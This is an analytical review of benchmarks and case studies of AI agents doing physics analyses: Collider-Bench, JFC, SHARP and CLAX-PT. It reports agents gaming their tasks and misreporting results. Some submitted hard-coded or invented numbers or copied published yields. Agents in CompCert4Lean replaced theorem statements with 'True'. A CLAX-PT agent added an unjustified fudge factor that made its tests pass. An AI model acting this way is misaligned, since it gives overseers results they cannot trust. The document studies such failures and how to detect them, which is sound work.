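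The scores also don't show where the factor of 12 came from. Faroughy and colleagues saw agents run the cross-section program for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass, mix normalisation conventions, or compute a rate correctly and then fail to apply it to the histogram. Any of these could inflate every bin equally. But a mistake in the cross section would probably also have shown up in the high-activity T6gg task, where Opus 4.7's mean error was only 0.64. The agent may instead have misapplied the activity requirement and let in events that belonged in the other region. If those events had a similar spread of missing momentum, the histogram would have kept its shape. The size of the mistake also varied between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the runs can't all have missed the same constant factor.

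A physicist might catch a total this wrong without knowing the published one, by comparing it with the number of signal events the collisions should have produced, which is luminosity times cross section times branching fraction. The high- and low-activity yields can't add up to more than that number, and a physicist would usually expect their sum to be well below it. An agent could run the same check if it thought to.

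On T2tt, however, correcting the total would have gained almost nothing, because Opus 4.7's full error was 0.42 and its shape error was 0.40. The supervised pair got within 0.33, so they must have improved the distribution across the bins, perhaps through the selection rules or the detector model. T2bW is similar for GPT-5.5, with a full error of 0.71 and a shape error of 0.68. In these cases, the physicist would have to contribute something harder to automate than a check on the total.

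Faroughy and colleagues tested the split between shape and total with a second set of tasks that required only the shape. The agents' shape errors on these tasks correlated strongly with their shape errors on the original tasks, especially for the best agents, so removing the need to normalise did not noticeably improve the rest of their work. The researchers suggest that a specialised module for checking cross sections and normalisation could raise scores without changing how agents select events.

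In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) propose more generally that physicists turn the settled parts of an analysis into validated software operations that any agent can call, leaving the agent to choose and combine them. They also warn that operations from different groups may assume different conventions for event weights or object definitions, so agents would need a way to check that the operations are compatible. If a normalisation module solved the T6gg problem, the agent would look more independent, but it would be relying on expertise that somebody had built into the tool.

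### How fair the comparison is

The most serious imbalance is that only the supervised pair could check their yields against the reference values. Faroughy and colleagues hid these values from the autonomous agents, but the agents could still have found the published yields, because each had the original paper and a tool for searching HEPData, the standard database of published collider results. The instructions forbade taking bin values from either source.

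This restriction makes sense for a benchmark, since an agent could otherwise copy the answer. But it also made the job harder for the autonomous agents. Recasters rely on comparison with a known result to find their mistakes, and without it the agents had to decide when their work was good enough.

The running times suggest that this mattered. Opus 4.7 stopped after 40 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 after 34, about a quarter of the time available. The agents usually stopped early even though their totals were often badly wrong, so a longer limit alone would probably not have helped much. A physicist looking at the published histogram would keep working after seeing that a total was 12 times too large, but an agent that doesn't know about the error has no particular reason to continue.

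An intermediate condition would help to separate judgement from access to the answer. Researchers could let an agent work alone but tell it, after its first submission, that its total is outside the acceptable range. They would then have to check that it found a genuine mistake and did not just rescale every bin to make the warning disappear. If Opus 4.7 fixed most of its totals this way, the physicist's advantage on those tasks would come more from feedback than from expertise. If it could not, the case for expert judgement would be much stronger.

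The choice of tasks also favours the baseline. Requiring a supervised solution first sensibly avoids impossible tasks, but it also excludes any task on which the supervised pair failed. Faroughy and colleagues don't report how many candidates, if any, they dropped for this reason. A fairer sample would include tasks that neither side had attempted and count failures for both.

Effort is harder to compare, because the hours and number of attempts behind the physicist's green lines are unknown. The plots partly compensate by showing each agent's best run of three, but we can't tell whether this gives the agents more or less opportunity than the physicist had.

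Another worry is that the "curated reference recasts" in the paper's definition of a task might include the supervised reproductions, in which case the physicist's work would be scored against itself. This seems unlikely. Faroughy and colleagues' selection criteria call for published yields or plots that someone can read off, and their captions describe the grey histograms as published yields. A reproduction that served as its own reference would also have an error of exactly zero, and the green and grey lines would coincide. But the paper doesn't list the source of each task's reference, so overlap on one or two tasks remains possible.

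Comparisons between the agents have a separate problem, because Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so a difference in their scores could come from the model or the harness. Menzo and colleagues, who include Collider-Bench in their survey of physics benchmarks, complain that such benchmarks generally fix the whole system at once. They want the task, starting files, model, provider, harness and tools specified separately, so that researchers can vary one at a time. They also want a full record of each trial, including researchers' interventions. Here, this would mean holding Opus 4.7, Claude Code and the tools constant while adding the physicist and the feedback in separate steps.

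### Whether the submitted numbers were genuine

Faroughy and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each run's results were genuine. It classed 87% of 364 runs as passed, 6% as failed and 6% as fabricated. "Passed" means only that the numbers trace back to a real attempt at simulation and analysis, however inaccurate. "Failed" means the agent left nothing to score, and "fabricated" means it submitted numbers without a complete analysis behind them. The main tasks account for only 180 runs, so the total presumably includes the shape-only tasks.

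Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of the fabrication, with smaller amounts from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Some agents wrote fallback numbers into their code or drew events from an invented distribution instead of running the simulation. Others used the published yields after their own selection rejected every event. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced scorable submissions in all their judged runs, so fabrication does not explain why they fell short of the baseline.

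How the benchmark handles these cases slightly affects the averages. It gives an empty submission an error of 1 but excludes fabricated runs, so an agent that invents its numbers can end up with a better average than one that submits nothing. All of Haiku 4.5's runs on two tasks were excluded for this reason. If an agent computed its yields but never wrote them to the output file, the judge can recover them, and the benchmark scores the recovered values.

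The judge saw the submitted histogram, the workspace files and an extract of up to 50,000 characters from the session log. It also saw the reference values so that it could spot copying. The extract might omit a telltale step from a long run. Faroughy and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with those of human reviewers, so the 6% figure is best treated as an estimate.

Collider-Bench also doesn't report running the judge on the supervised reproductions. The judge counts an autonomous agent's made-up efficiency or scaling factor as fabrication. A physicist who could see the target might make a similar adjustment and call it a correction for detector effects, which would sometimes be good physics and sometimes tuning to the answer. Applying the same standard to both the agents and the physicists would make the comparison more convincing.

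### The case that agents can already do this alone

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, which they first published in March, two months before Collider-Bench, and revised in June. They argue that particle physicists underestimate current agents and constrain them too tightly. Their framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), gives Claude Code a short description of a measurement and lets it design the selection, estimate backgrounds and uncertainties, fit the data and write up the result. Other agents review each stage and can send the work back.

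The evidence consists of six measurements on real CERN data. Five use data from ALEPH, an experiment at an earlier collider, and one uses data from CMS. Moreno and colleagues compared nine numbers from these analyses with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The exception was the width of the Z boson, which came out 3.4 standard deviations too low. They traced this to an imperfect correction for how selection efficiency varied with collision energy.

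Faroughy and colleagues cite the March paper among several recent demonstrations. They argue that these demonstrations test whether an agent can carry out an analysis, not whether its answer matches a quantitative reference. They also argue that the demonstrations don't show that the custom framework improves on an ordinary agent given the same task. Their own results illustrate the first point. The judge found a genuine attempt in 87% of runs, but the agents met the accuracy threshold in only 6 of the 60 pairings of agent and task.

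The objection is harder to apply to the June version, which makes nine numerical comparisons, but agreement with a published value can be weak evidence. The CMS analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay to pairs of tau particles, relative to the accepted theory's prediction. The agent got 1.20 ± 1.13, and the published value is 1.01 ± 0.41. With an uncertainty as large as the agent's, a result of 0 or 3 would also have agreed to within two standard deviations. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this and present the measurement as a demonstration of correctness and reproducibility, not as a competitive result. Collider-Bench calculates error without considering an agent's stated uncertainty, so an agent cannot pass just by reporting a large one.

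Access to the answer is a problem here too, because the agents could consult the literature and the mass of the Z boson is well known. To avoid being swayed by the expected answer, physicists keep the most important data hidden until they have settled the method, and JFC does the same. Even so, the first fit to the full CMS data gave 0.34, while the theory predicts 1. The agent then replaced an assumed uncertainty on one background with a measurement it had already made but not used, and the result moved to 1.20. The change was reasonable, but the agent made it after seeing a disappointing result, so the final agreement is less impressive than it would have been on the first attempt.

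"Autonomous" also means something slightly different in this work. A human has to approve the analysis before the agents may examine the full data, and can request changes or stop it. The published timings include further human review after that point. Moreno and colleagues describe the framework as "nearly fully autonomous", which is fair. It involves far less supervision than an earlier measurement by Badea, Chen, Maggi and Lee, in which a physicist gave detailed feedback after each of the agent's attempts. But the framework doesn't quite meet Collider-Bench's standard of no human intervention during a run.

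These results conflict less than the titles and abstracts suggest, because an analysis of real data gives an agent a way to notice a wrong total. One of JFC's reviewing agents raises an automatic alarm if data and simulation differ by more than a factor of five in a region where physicists know what to expect. This check should catch a simulation of ordinary collisions that is 12 times too large. Collider-Bench agents predict only the yields of hypothetical particles, so they can't make the comparison with data that would expose their most common mistake.

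JFC also supplies more expertise in advance by including the field's conventions in its instructions. Moreno and colleagues consider this unavoidable because general models can't reliably guess the conventions. Faroughy and colleagues similarly conclude that conventions and normalisation are where an expert is most needed, but they have a physicist provide that expertise during the work. Each JFC analysis also takes roughly 10 hours, including waits for usage limits, and goes through repeated reviews, whereas a Collider-Bench agent works in a single session. Nobody appears to have run JFC on the Collider-Bench tasks. Doing so would show whether written conventions and reviewing agents can replace the physicist.

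In their June revision, Moreno and colleagues call the two efforts "complementary". They concede that Collider-Bench provides controlled measurements that their single-run demonstrations do not, while JFC tests how far an agent can take a complete analysis. They also report that their agents often identified a problem correctly and recorded it as a limitation but didn't fix it, which fits the Collider-Bench results. A supervising physicist can refuse to accept the work until the agent fixes the problem.

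### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of the models scored on Collider-Bench. Shih was still presenting the same models in August 2026, and the abstract of Palacios Schweitzer's September talk adds no new results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with later models.

Scores on another benchmark suggest that a rerun could give quite different results. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench released 70 tasks from scientific research, including data analysis, simulation and proof. Opus 4.8, the successor to the model in the supervised baseline, solved 10.5% of them, and Opus 5 solved 30.0%. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. Both models came out in September, less than four months after Opus 4.8.

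The older models' scores are low partly because the reviewers rejected tasks that the best systems of the time could solve easily. The tasks are also quite different from recasting, and we can't tell from the scores whether the newer models would choose the right cross section for T6gg. But the scores make it risky to use the May results as evidence of what agents can do now, because a model that is much better at long scientific tasks might well check its own totals.

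Rerunning the autonomous agent three times on each of the ten tasks would cost about $430 in model fees, at Opus 4.7's average of $14.21 per run, plus computing time. Updating the supervised baseline would take more effort, preferably from a physicist who hasn't already worked through these tasks with access to the answers.

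## SHARP: a supervised reproduction with every human message classified

In April 2026, the month before Collider-Bench appeared, another group of physicists published *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents SHARP, a procedure for a researcher and an agent to reproduce a published data analysis together, and reports a supervised reproduction with a count of every message the human sent. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma also co-wrote Collider-Bench, which gives no such count for its baseline. Birk and colleagues meant SHARP as a way of working, not as a standard for judging autonomous agents.

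### From a plan to finished code

Birk and colleagues regard reproduction as translation. Ideally, a paper describes its analysis completely, and the agent only has to turn the description into code. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the version before the one used in the Collider-Bench baseline.

The agent starts by reading the paper and asking the researcher about anything unclear. It then proposes a plan that divides the work into tasks, ten by default, and marks some of them as checkpoints. The researcher can change any part of the plan. Once they approve it, the agent converts it into a file that controls the rest of the run.

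The agent works through the plan one task at a time. It reads the results of earlier tasks from the saved code and a few small project files, so the model has less text to process and the researcher can pause the run between tasks. Within a task, the agent delegates to subagents with narrower instructions. One extracts details from the paper, others write the code and its tests, another handles the statistics, and a critic checks that the code is modular, testable and robust.

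At a checkpoint, the agent stops, summarises its work, and tells the researcher how to run the code and where problems are likely. The researcher then approves the work or asks for changes. The agent's advice saves time, but a researcher who follows it will check most closely the parts where the agent already expects problems.

In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme, the researcher is a collaborator during planning and mostly an approver afterwards. This is a less active role than the Collider-Bench physicist had.

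### Recognising top quarks

The test case comes from *ParticleNet* (Qu and Gouskos, 2019), which introduced a neural network that classifies jets. When a fast-moving top quark decays into three lighter quarks, their sprays of particles can merge into a single jet, and physicists want to distinguish such jets from ordinary ones. ParticleNet treats a jet as an unordered cloud of particles. For each particle, it finds the nearest neighbours, combines the particle's properties with its differences from each neighbour, and averages the results. After several rounds of this, it averages over the whole jet and outputs a probability that the jet came from a top quark.

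Birk and colleagues chose the smaller version, ParticleNet-Lite, because it needs only moderate computing power. It has about 26,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 366,000 in the full network. The agent had to download and prepare a public dataset of two million simulated jets, then write, train and evaluate the network.

The researchers compared their results with the original paper's on four measures. Accuracy is the share of jets that the network classifies correctly. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. The other two measure background rejection. To calculate rejection at 30% signal efficiency, they set the network's threshold so that it accepts 30% of top-quark jets, then divide the total number of background jets by the number it wrongly accepts. A rejection of 1,262 means the network wrongly accepts one background jet in 1,262.

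Qu and Gouskos trained the network nine times from different random starting points. They reported the run with the median accuracy and used the standard deviation across all nine as the uncertainty. SHARP followed the same method.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Rejection at 50% efficiency | Rejection at 30% efficiency | Human messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.937 | 0.9844 | 325 ± 5 | 1262 ± 49 | Not applicable |
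| SHARP run 1 | 0.938 | 0.9844 | 318 ± 7 | 1278 ± 41 | 9 |
| SHARP run 2 | 0.938 | 0.9844 | 317 ± 7 | 1188 ± 41 | 24 |
| SHARP run 3 | 0.938 | 0.9845 | 323 ± 6 | 1147 ± 50 | 31 |

Birk and colleagues reasonably say that all three runs agree with the published result. The largest discrepancy is run 3's rejection of 1147, which is about 9% below the original, or about 1.6 standard deviations when the two uncertainties are combined. This difference also comes from very few jets. If half of the 400,000 test jets are background, as in the dataset overall, the original network let through about 158 background jets and run 3's network let through about 174.

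The same noise makes rejection at 30% a weak test by itself. ResNeXt-50, a much larger network that Qu and Gouskos tested for comparison, scored 1147 ± 58, the same central value as run 3. Rejection at 50% separates the two better. Run 3 scored 323, close to ParticleNet-Lite's 325 and well above ResNeXt-50's 302.

The agent probably did not invent these numbers. A human expert wrote a separate evaluation script and used it to check individual trained networks from the SHARP runs, loading only each network's definition and weights.

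### Nine messages or thirty-one

To describe the human's part, Birk and colleagues wrote a program that uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to assign two labels to each human message. The model receives the full conversation as context.

The type describes the message's role. An essential message is needed for the reproduction to be faithful to the paper. An optional message asks for something beyond the paper. A meta message, such as "commit now" (save the current code), steers the workflow.

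The complexity label is meant to reflect how much worse off the agent would be without the message. Approvals and error reports are labelled easy; a concrete parameter, dataset or correction is medium; and dense guidance, an insight into method or a definition of the project's scope is hard.

| Type | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 3 (1 hard, 1 medium, 1 easy) | 10 (3 hard, 6 medium, 1 easy) | 15 (2 hard, 13 medium) |
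| Optional | 1 (hard) | 2 (1 medium, 1 easy) | 3 (2 medium, 1 easy) |
| Meta | 5 (all easy) | 12 (all easy) | 13 (1 medium, 12 easy) |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 31 |

Each total includes the opening prompt, which the model rated hard and essential every time. The prompt named the paper, limited the job to ParticleNet-Lite and top quarks, listed the measures to reproduce, and set engineering requirements such as a quick test mode. Excluding this prompt, which isn't an intervention, leaves at most 8, 23 and 30 interventions, of which 2, 9 and 14 were essential.

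The number of hard messages barely changed, with two in run 1, three in run 2 and two in run 3. Most of the extra messages in runs 2 and 3 were either easy meta messages or medium essential ones, which Birk and colleagues describe as concrete corrections and clarifications.

Run 3 therefore had seven times as many essential interventions as run 1 and ended up with much the same network. The extra messages may still have helped. People tend to step in when something has gone wrong, so run 3 may have started badly and needed the help to catch up. Or the researcher may have been fussier that day. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

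Another possibility is that many of the corrections made the code more faithful without affecting the score. Birk and colleagues report that the agent sometimes departed from the paper in small ways, such as in the learning-rate schedule (how fast the network adjusts during training) or in how the network combines information from neighbouring particles. These departures typically made little difference to the results. For example, Qu and Gouskos average over the neighbours, whereas the earlier network they adapted takes the maximum. If an agent used the maximum, a message correcting it would be needed for a faithful reproduction, even if the accuracy stayed at 0.938.

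Most of these corrections probably drew the agent's attention to details more than they added to its knowledge, because the details were in the paper and the agent could have read them. Filling the gaps in the Collider-Bench papers requires knowledge from outside the papers.

Message counts also depend on how people write, since one researcher might put five corrections into one message while another sends them separately. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) labelled the messages in three experiments run by people and agents. It counted tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as well as messages, which partly addresses this problem. In the first experiment, 83% of the messages about decisions involved interpretation or judgement, but these contained 96% of the tokens.

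The counts also exclude work that left no message. A researcher who spends an hour reading the code at a checkpoint and then approves it adds one easy message. Birk and colleagues say that each run took roughly one working day, during which the user ran two reproductions in parallel and did unrelated work in between, but they don't report how many hours of attention the user gave. A problem in one run could also have alerted the user to the same problem in the other, so the user's interventions in the two runs may not be fully independent.

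A supervised run may need no help. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people and agents worked together on 25 reproductions of published computations, and the human evaluators reported that the agent completed 19 of them alone after two set-up steps.

### A model's guess about a missing message

The complexity label depends on how the run would have gone without the message, which Haiku 4.5 has to guess from the transcript. A researcher's correction to the learning rate looks valuable if the agent adopts it, but the transcript can't show whether the agent's own critic would have caught the mistake one task later.

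Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels the finished transcript of an agent's failure can't distinguish what caused the failure from what happened alongside it. To find the cause, they argue, researchers have to return to the moment in question, change only what the agent sees, and let it continue. For SHARP, this would mean restoring the project to its state before a human message, leaving the message out, and comparing the results. Since SHARP saves its state between tasks, this should be practical at least for messages sent at those points.

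Using Haiku 4.5 as the rater adds to the uncertainty, because it has to judge what the much stronger Opus 4.6 would have worked out unaided. Haiku failed every Collider-Bench task on average, and it may overrate help that Opus didn't need. Birk and colleagues don't report comparing its labels with a human's or repeating the ratings. For the X-ray experiments, two models labelled each message and a third settled disagreements. Such disagreements help identify unstable labels, although models can also make the same mistake. The SHARP paper prints the opening prompt but none of the later messages, so readers can't check the other labels from the paper.

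The meta messages, which make up 30 of the 64, may also matter, as *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests. In that project, one expert directed many agents in translating a compiler, and the mathematical proof that it works correctly, from one proof language to another. Of 1,071 human messages, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. But the workflow included an audit of the translated theorems before the agents began most of the proofs. The first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove and unrelated to the compiler. Scheduling that audit, a coordination task, prevented a great deal of worthless work.

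### The truth-label leak

The most serious mistake that Birk and colleagues describe happened while they were developing SHARP. *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019) describes how physicists made the public dataset, which stores the energy and momentum of up to 200 particles per jet. Birk and colleagues report that the files also contain a "truth-label particle", which reveals whether the jet came from a top quark. If the code loads this entry along with the real particles, the network can read the label instead of learning to recognise jets.

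This happened during development, and the automated tests didn't detect it because the data loaded correctly, the network trained, and the evaluation produced valid numbers. Reading the ParticleNet paper more carefully might not have helped either, because the trap is in the dataset. Birk and colleagues use this example to argue that human oversight remains essential.

The leak is good evidence that somebody needs to know about the dataset, but weaker evidence that a person has to be present during the run. A network that has access to the label should be almost perfectly accurate, so an automatic warning for accuracy above a threshold such as 96% would probably catch the problem. But somebody has to think of adding the warning, and for a new classifier nobody would know in advance what accuracy is suspiciously high.

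Birk and colleagues say that the leak didn't occur in the three reported runs, but they don't say whether they had changed the set-up to prevent it. If they had, the message counts would omit the most valuable human help in the project.

The leak also shows that the complexity scale's criteria can conflict. If a researcher had written, "You're loading the truth label; remove it," the message would be medium because it is a concrete correction. But it should be hard based on how much worse off the agent would be without it, since the whole result would be meaningless. A short warning about a fatal mistake could therefore get the same label as a reminder about a minor setting.

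### No run without the researcher

Birk and colleagues report no autonomous run, so their results can't show how much the researcher improved the reproduction. The obvious test is to run the agent from the same opening prompt without the checkpoints. If it also reached an accuracy of 0.938 and a rejection of around 1200, the researcher's messages would have mattered mainly for the faithfulness of the code, which those measures barely test. If it loaded the truth label, the case for supervision would be much stronger.

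An autonomous version could also automate some of the supervision. Birk and colleagues found that repeatedly prompting the agent to cross-check its work usually caught small departures from the paper. These prompts contain no physics, and a program could send one after every task.

Any such comparison would have to give both agents the same information. In SHARP, the researcher and the agent both had the paper, so they knew the scores they had to reach. The agent could also visit GitHub, and Birk and colleagues saw it occasionally consult public code associated with the target paper. This is sensible if the aim is a working reproduction, but an agent that finds a setting in the code doesn't need a researcher to point it out, and part of the "translation" is then from code to code. Birk and colleagues don't say which runs involved such lookups, so the lookups could explain some of the difference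 between 3 essential messages and 15.

In a later collider-theory project, Devoto, Melnikov and colleagues (2026, *From nested soft-collinear subtraction to NNLO QCD predictions with large language models*) had one group of agents write a difficult calculation under close expert guidance and another do so largely alone. However, the groups also had different source material and access to computing.

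## CLAX-PT: a record of what one physicist had to supply

Birk and colleagues counted the researcher's messages in SHARP, but they couldn't tell which ones the agent could have done without. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes a single project and reports, for the most important interventions, what the agent had tried, what the physicist told it, and what happened next. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Nguyen supervised Claude Code as it built CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster.

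Collider-Bench leaves open how much of the physicist's advantage came from seeing the answer. CLAX-PT helps with this question because Nguyen's agent could compare its numbers with those of an established program, CLASS-PT, at any time, so any help it still needed must have been something other than the answer. Nobody seems to have compared autonomous agents with CLAX-PT, though, so it isn't a supervised baseline.

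### What the software computes

Gravity has gathered galaxies into clusters and filaments, in a pattern that depends on what the universe contains and how it has expanded. Cosmologists summarise the pattern in a power spectrum, which gives how strongly galaxy density varies at each length scale. They calculate the power spectrum for many possible universes and see which ones match a survey's.

On the largest scales this is fairly easy, because the variations are small and grow in proportion to their starting size. On smaller scales the variations affect each other, and there is no exact solution, as Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026) explain in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*. Perturbation theory therefore adds corrections to the simple result. The first set is called the one-loop correction, and CLASS-PT and CLAX-PT both stop there. The theory can't predict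 some quantities, such as how closely galaxies follow the dark matter, so researchers must fit these to the data as well.

*Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLASS-PT, which typically takes about 0.3 seconds to calculate predictions for one possible universe. CLAX-PT does the same calculation in JAX, a Python library that also calculates how each prediction changes with each input. Those derivatives allow faster fitting methods when there are many unknown quantities.

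The trouble in Nguyen's project came from a small feature of the power spectrum. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart than a little closer or farther. This preference appears in the spectrum as wiggles called baryon acoustic oscillations. Large flows of matter have since moved galaxies around and blurred the pattern, so the calculation has to shrink the wiggles, a step called damping.

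The damping depends on direction. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, which is partly due to the galaxy's own motion. The flows therefore blur the map more along the line of sight than across it. Leaving out a factor for how galaxies trace matter and how their velocities distort the map, Chudaykin and colleagues give the simplest version of the damped spectrum as:

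P(k, μ) = P_smooth(k) + exp[−k²Σ²(μ)] × P_wiggle(k)

Here k is larger for smaller scales, and μ describes direction, running from 0 across the line of sight to 1 along it. The strength of the damping is:

Σ²(μ) = [1 + fμ²(2 + f)]Σ₀² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)δΣ²

The growth rate f measures how fast structure is forming. The program computes Σ₀² and δΣ² from the smooth part of the spectrum. The damping is Σ₀² across the line of sight, where μ is 0, and (1 + f)²Σ₀² along it, where the last term vanishes. With a growth rate of 0.75, the damping is about three times as strong along the line of sight as across it.

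Surveys usually reduce this dependence on direction to three averages. The monopole is the plain average over all directions, while the quadrupole and hexadecapole are weighted to show differences between directions.

### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

CLASS-PT computes these averages in two ways. Without damping, the one-loop terms depend on direction only through powers of μ², so its developers could compute the averages in advance and store them in tables. With damping, μ also appears inside an exponential, so the program must build the full spectrum as a function of direction and damp the wiggles by the right amount at each angle before averaging numerically with 40 sample points.

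The agent had followed a branch of CLASS-PT that didn't allow for direction-dependent damping. Its errors ranged from 8% to 86%, and it spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients to reduce them. No fixed coefficients could have worked in general, because the program couldn't damp each direction differently after averaging over direction.

Each of these sessions looked sensible by itself. The agent recorded its attempts in a shared changelog and read it in later sessions to avoid repeating them. Nguyen found the record methodical, with no contradictions or repetition. The changelog showed which coefficients had already failed, but no single entry showed that all the coefficients belonged to the same unworkable design.

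The physicist first used a generic prompt to ask the agent to reconsider its design, but the agent kept the design. The physicist then named the missing physics, anisotropic (direction-dependent) damping of the baryon acoustic oscillations. The agent rebuilt the code to calculate the spectrum direction by direction, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

The agent already had access to the information in the physicist's hint but didn't recognise that it was relevant. Chudaykin and colleagues had published the formula and the procedure six years earlier, and had warned that ignoring direction in the damping leaves noticeable oscillating errors. The agent had also finished mapping CLASS-PT's code before the physicist stepped in. In Nguyen's view, recognising the relevance of this information requires knowing what the physics should look like, in particular whether the result should vary with direction.

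A more modest explanation is that the hint only told the agent where to look. CLASS-PT contains a branch for anisotropic damping, so an agent given that phrase can search for the matching code without understanding why the old design failed. Nguyen acknowledges that the project can't rule this out, because nobody tried the alternatives on the same stuck agent. One test could give it only the location of the code, and another only the physics. A third could try the generic prompt on a fresh agent that hadn't read 33 sessions of notes about coefficients.

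The number 33 also depends on how the physicist chose to supervise. Nguyen deliberately held off intervening until several sessions had passed without progress, and now recommends calling in a human after about five to ten such sessions. Nguyen estimates that this rule would have caught the problem at session 30 instead of session 56. The agent did not get unstuck by itself, but earlier intervention would have made the recorded failure much shorter.

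### A correction that passed every test

The day after the redesign, the agent added a correction to the calculation, with a coefficient α that it set to 0.27. With this correction, the code passed all its tests. Nine spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1% at hundreds of scales.

But α did not correspond to anything in the theory. The agent had chosen its value to make the results match for one set of cosmological parameters, and the tests used the same set. Nguyen argues that the code would have given wrong predictions for any other universe. Because the software is meant to compare many possible universes, it would have been useless even though it appeared finished.

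The project had an explicit rule against fudge factors, and the physicist applied it by asking whether α = 0.27 appeared anywhere in CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it didn't. Setting α to zero pushed the errors back above 1%, which suggested that the correction was compensating for something missing. The fix was to rederive the damping from CLASS-PT's source code and put the full direction-dependent formula into the new loop over directions. This removed the need for α, 50 minutes after it was introduced.

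So the redesign had apparently given the agent the right structure but not the complete formula. The false correction compensated for the same physics that the agent had missed for 33 sessions. The two episodes are less independent than they look, because both concern the same idea about how damping works.

Setting α to zero would not have been enough to justify rejecting it. Removing a genuine part of the theory would also raise the errors, so the test shows only that a term affects them. The question about CLASS-PT was more informative and took little knowledge of cosmology to ask. Nguyen suggests requiring that question whenever an agent introduces a new parameter. If that worked, this part of the physicist's contribution could be written into the agent's instructions, which would be much harder to do with the hint about damping.

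More tests might also have caught the problem. CLASS-PT can produce reference results for a hundred sets of cosmological parameters in a few minutes, and by Nguyen's account α would have been wrong for all but one of them. Oddly, Nguyen lists testing at several sets of parameters among the practices that proved critical, but also says that such tests were in use from the start and did not expose α. Perhaps nobody ran them on the new version in those 50 minutes. This episode is evidence for the value of the physicist's question, but only indirect evidence for the value of wider tests.

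Another weakness of checking everything against CLASS-PT is that CLASS-PT itself makes approximations. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (Philcox 2026) compared it with a fuller calculation at the same one-loop level. The monopoles agreed to within 1%, but the quadrupoles and hexadecapoles differed by up to 4%. Much of the gap came from how CLASS-PT simplifies the damping, and with damping switched off the two programs agreed to within 0.2%. An agent that treated the damping more exactly than CLASS-PT could therefore have failed tests that required agreement within 1%. It would also have struggled with the question of whether its extra terms appeared in CLASS-PT.

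The differences probably do little harm in practice, since Philcox found that, at one-loop order, these approximations hardly bias the inferred cosmological parameters. But they complicate Nguyen's distinction between getting the right numbers and getting them for the right reasons, because CLASS-PT was the standard for both in this project. Kobayashi and Akitsu, who wrote a separate differentiable program for the same calculation, also checked theirs against direct numerical integration and found errors of around 0.01%. This check tests whether a program solves its equations correctly without relying on another program's approximations.

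### Auditing the fifteen issues

Nguyen documented 15 issues during the project and classified each by how much the physicist had intervened, whereas SHARP's labels describe the role of each message. According to Nguyen's abstract, the agent resolved ten issues alone, the physicist sped up the resolution of two, and three needed the physicist's judgement. The appendix lists each issue and gives slightly different counts.

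| How the issue was handled | Abstract | Rows of the appendix table | Appendix summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Agent, speeded up by the physicist | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physicist's judgement needed | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Change to a test | Not separate | Not separate | 1 |

The most awkward entry is the introduction of α, which the table lists in its own row and counts as autonomous. The agent did add α without help, but adding a false correction is hardly the same as resolving an issue. The other entry whose classification changes is a revision to one of the tests, which needed a different measure because percentage errors become meaningless where the hexadecapole crosses zero. The table counts this revision as the agent's work, but the summary puts it in its own category, which leaves the introduction of α among the agent's ten.

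Apart from those two entries, the agent fixed nine bugs alone, including a matrix stored in the wrong order and an unnecessary unit conversion. Such mistakes can take a person hours to find, but a comparison with CLASS-PT immediately shows that something is wrong and whether a change has helped.

The three issues that needed judgement also overlap. Two are presumably the introduction and removal of α, which Nguyen says readers could reasonably count as one issue, and the third is the redesign. All three concern direction-dependent damping, so they are better evidence of one serious gap in the agent's understanding than of three separate gaps.

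In the two cases where the physicist sped up the work, the agent had been comparing the shapes of curves and missed that their size was wrong. This resembles the trouble with totals in Collider-Bench, except that here the agent had the reference values and could have seen the discrepancy with a different comparison. The main text and the appendix differ on which two bugs these were.

Such disagreements are hard to settle now because the development log recorded each technical fix but not who had proposed it, and the session transcripts were gone from the disk by the time of the audit. The classification therefore rests on the physicist's memory, cross-checked against the agent's review of its session logs. Without the transcripts, nobody can work out what the project cost in model fees either.

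As a check, a second pass rebuilt the table from the same log without reference to the first version. The two versions matched on the type of problem in all 15 rows and on the level of intervention in 12. The three mismatches were all among the only four rows where the table records the physicist as having any part in the solution.

Two of these three are the bugs whose fixes the physicist supposedly sped up, but which one pass classified as fixed by the agent alone. The third is the redesign, where the passes differ on whether the generic prompt had failed before the physicist gave the hint or whether there had only been the hint. The supervisor presumably remembers such a striking failure correctly, but a reader can't confirm it from the classification, and it is the main evidence that the agent needed to be told about the physics and not just that its design might be wrong.

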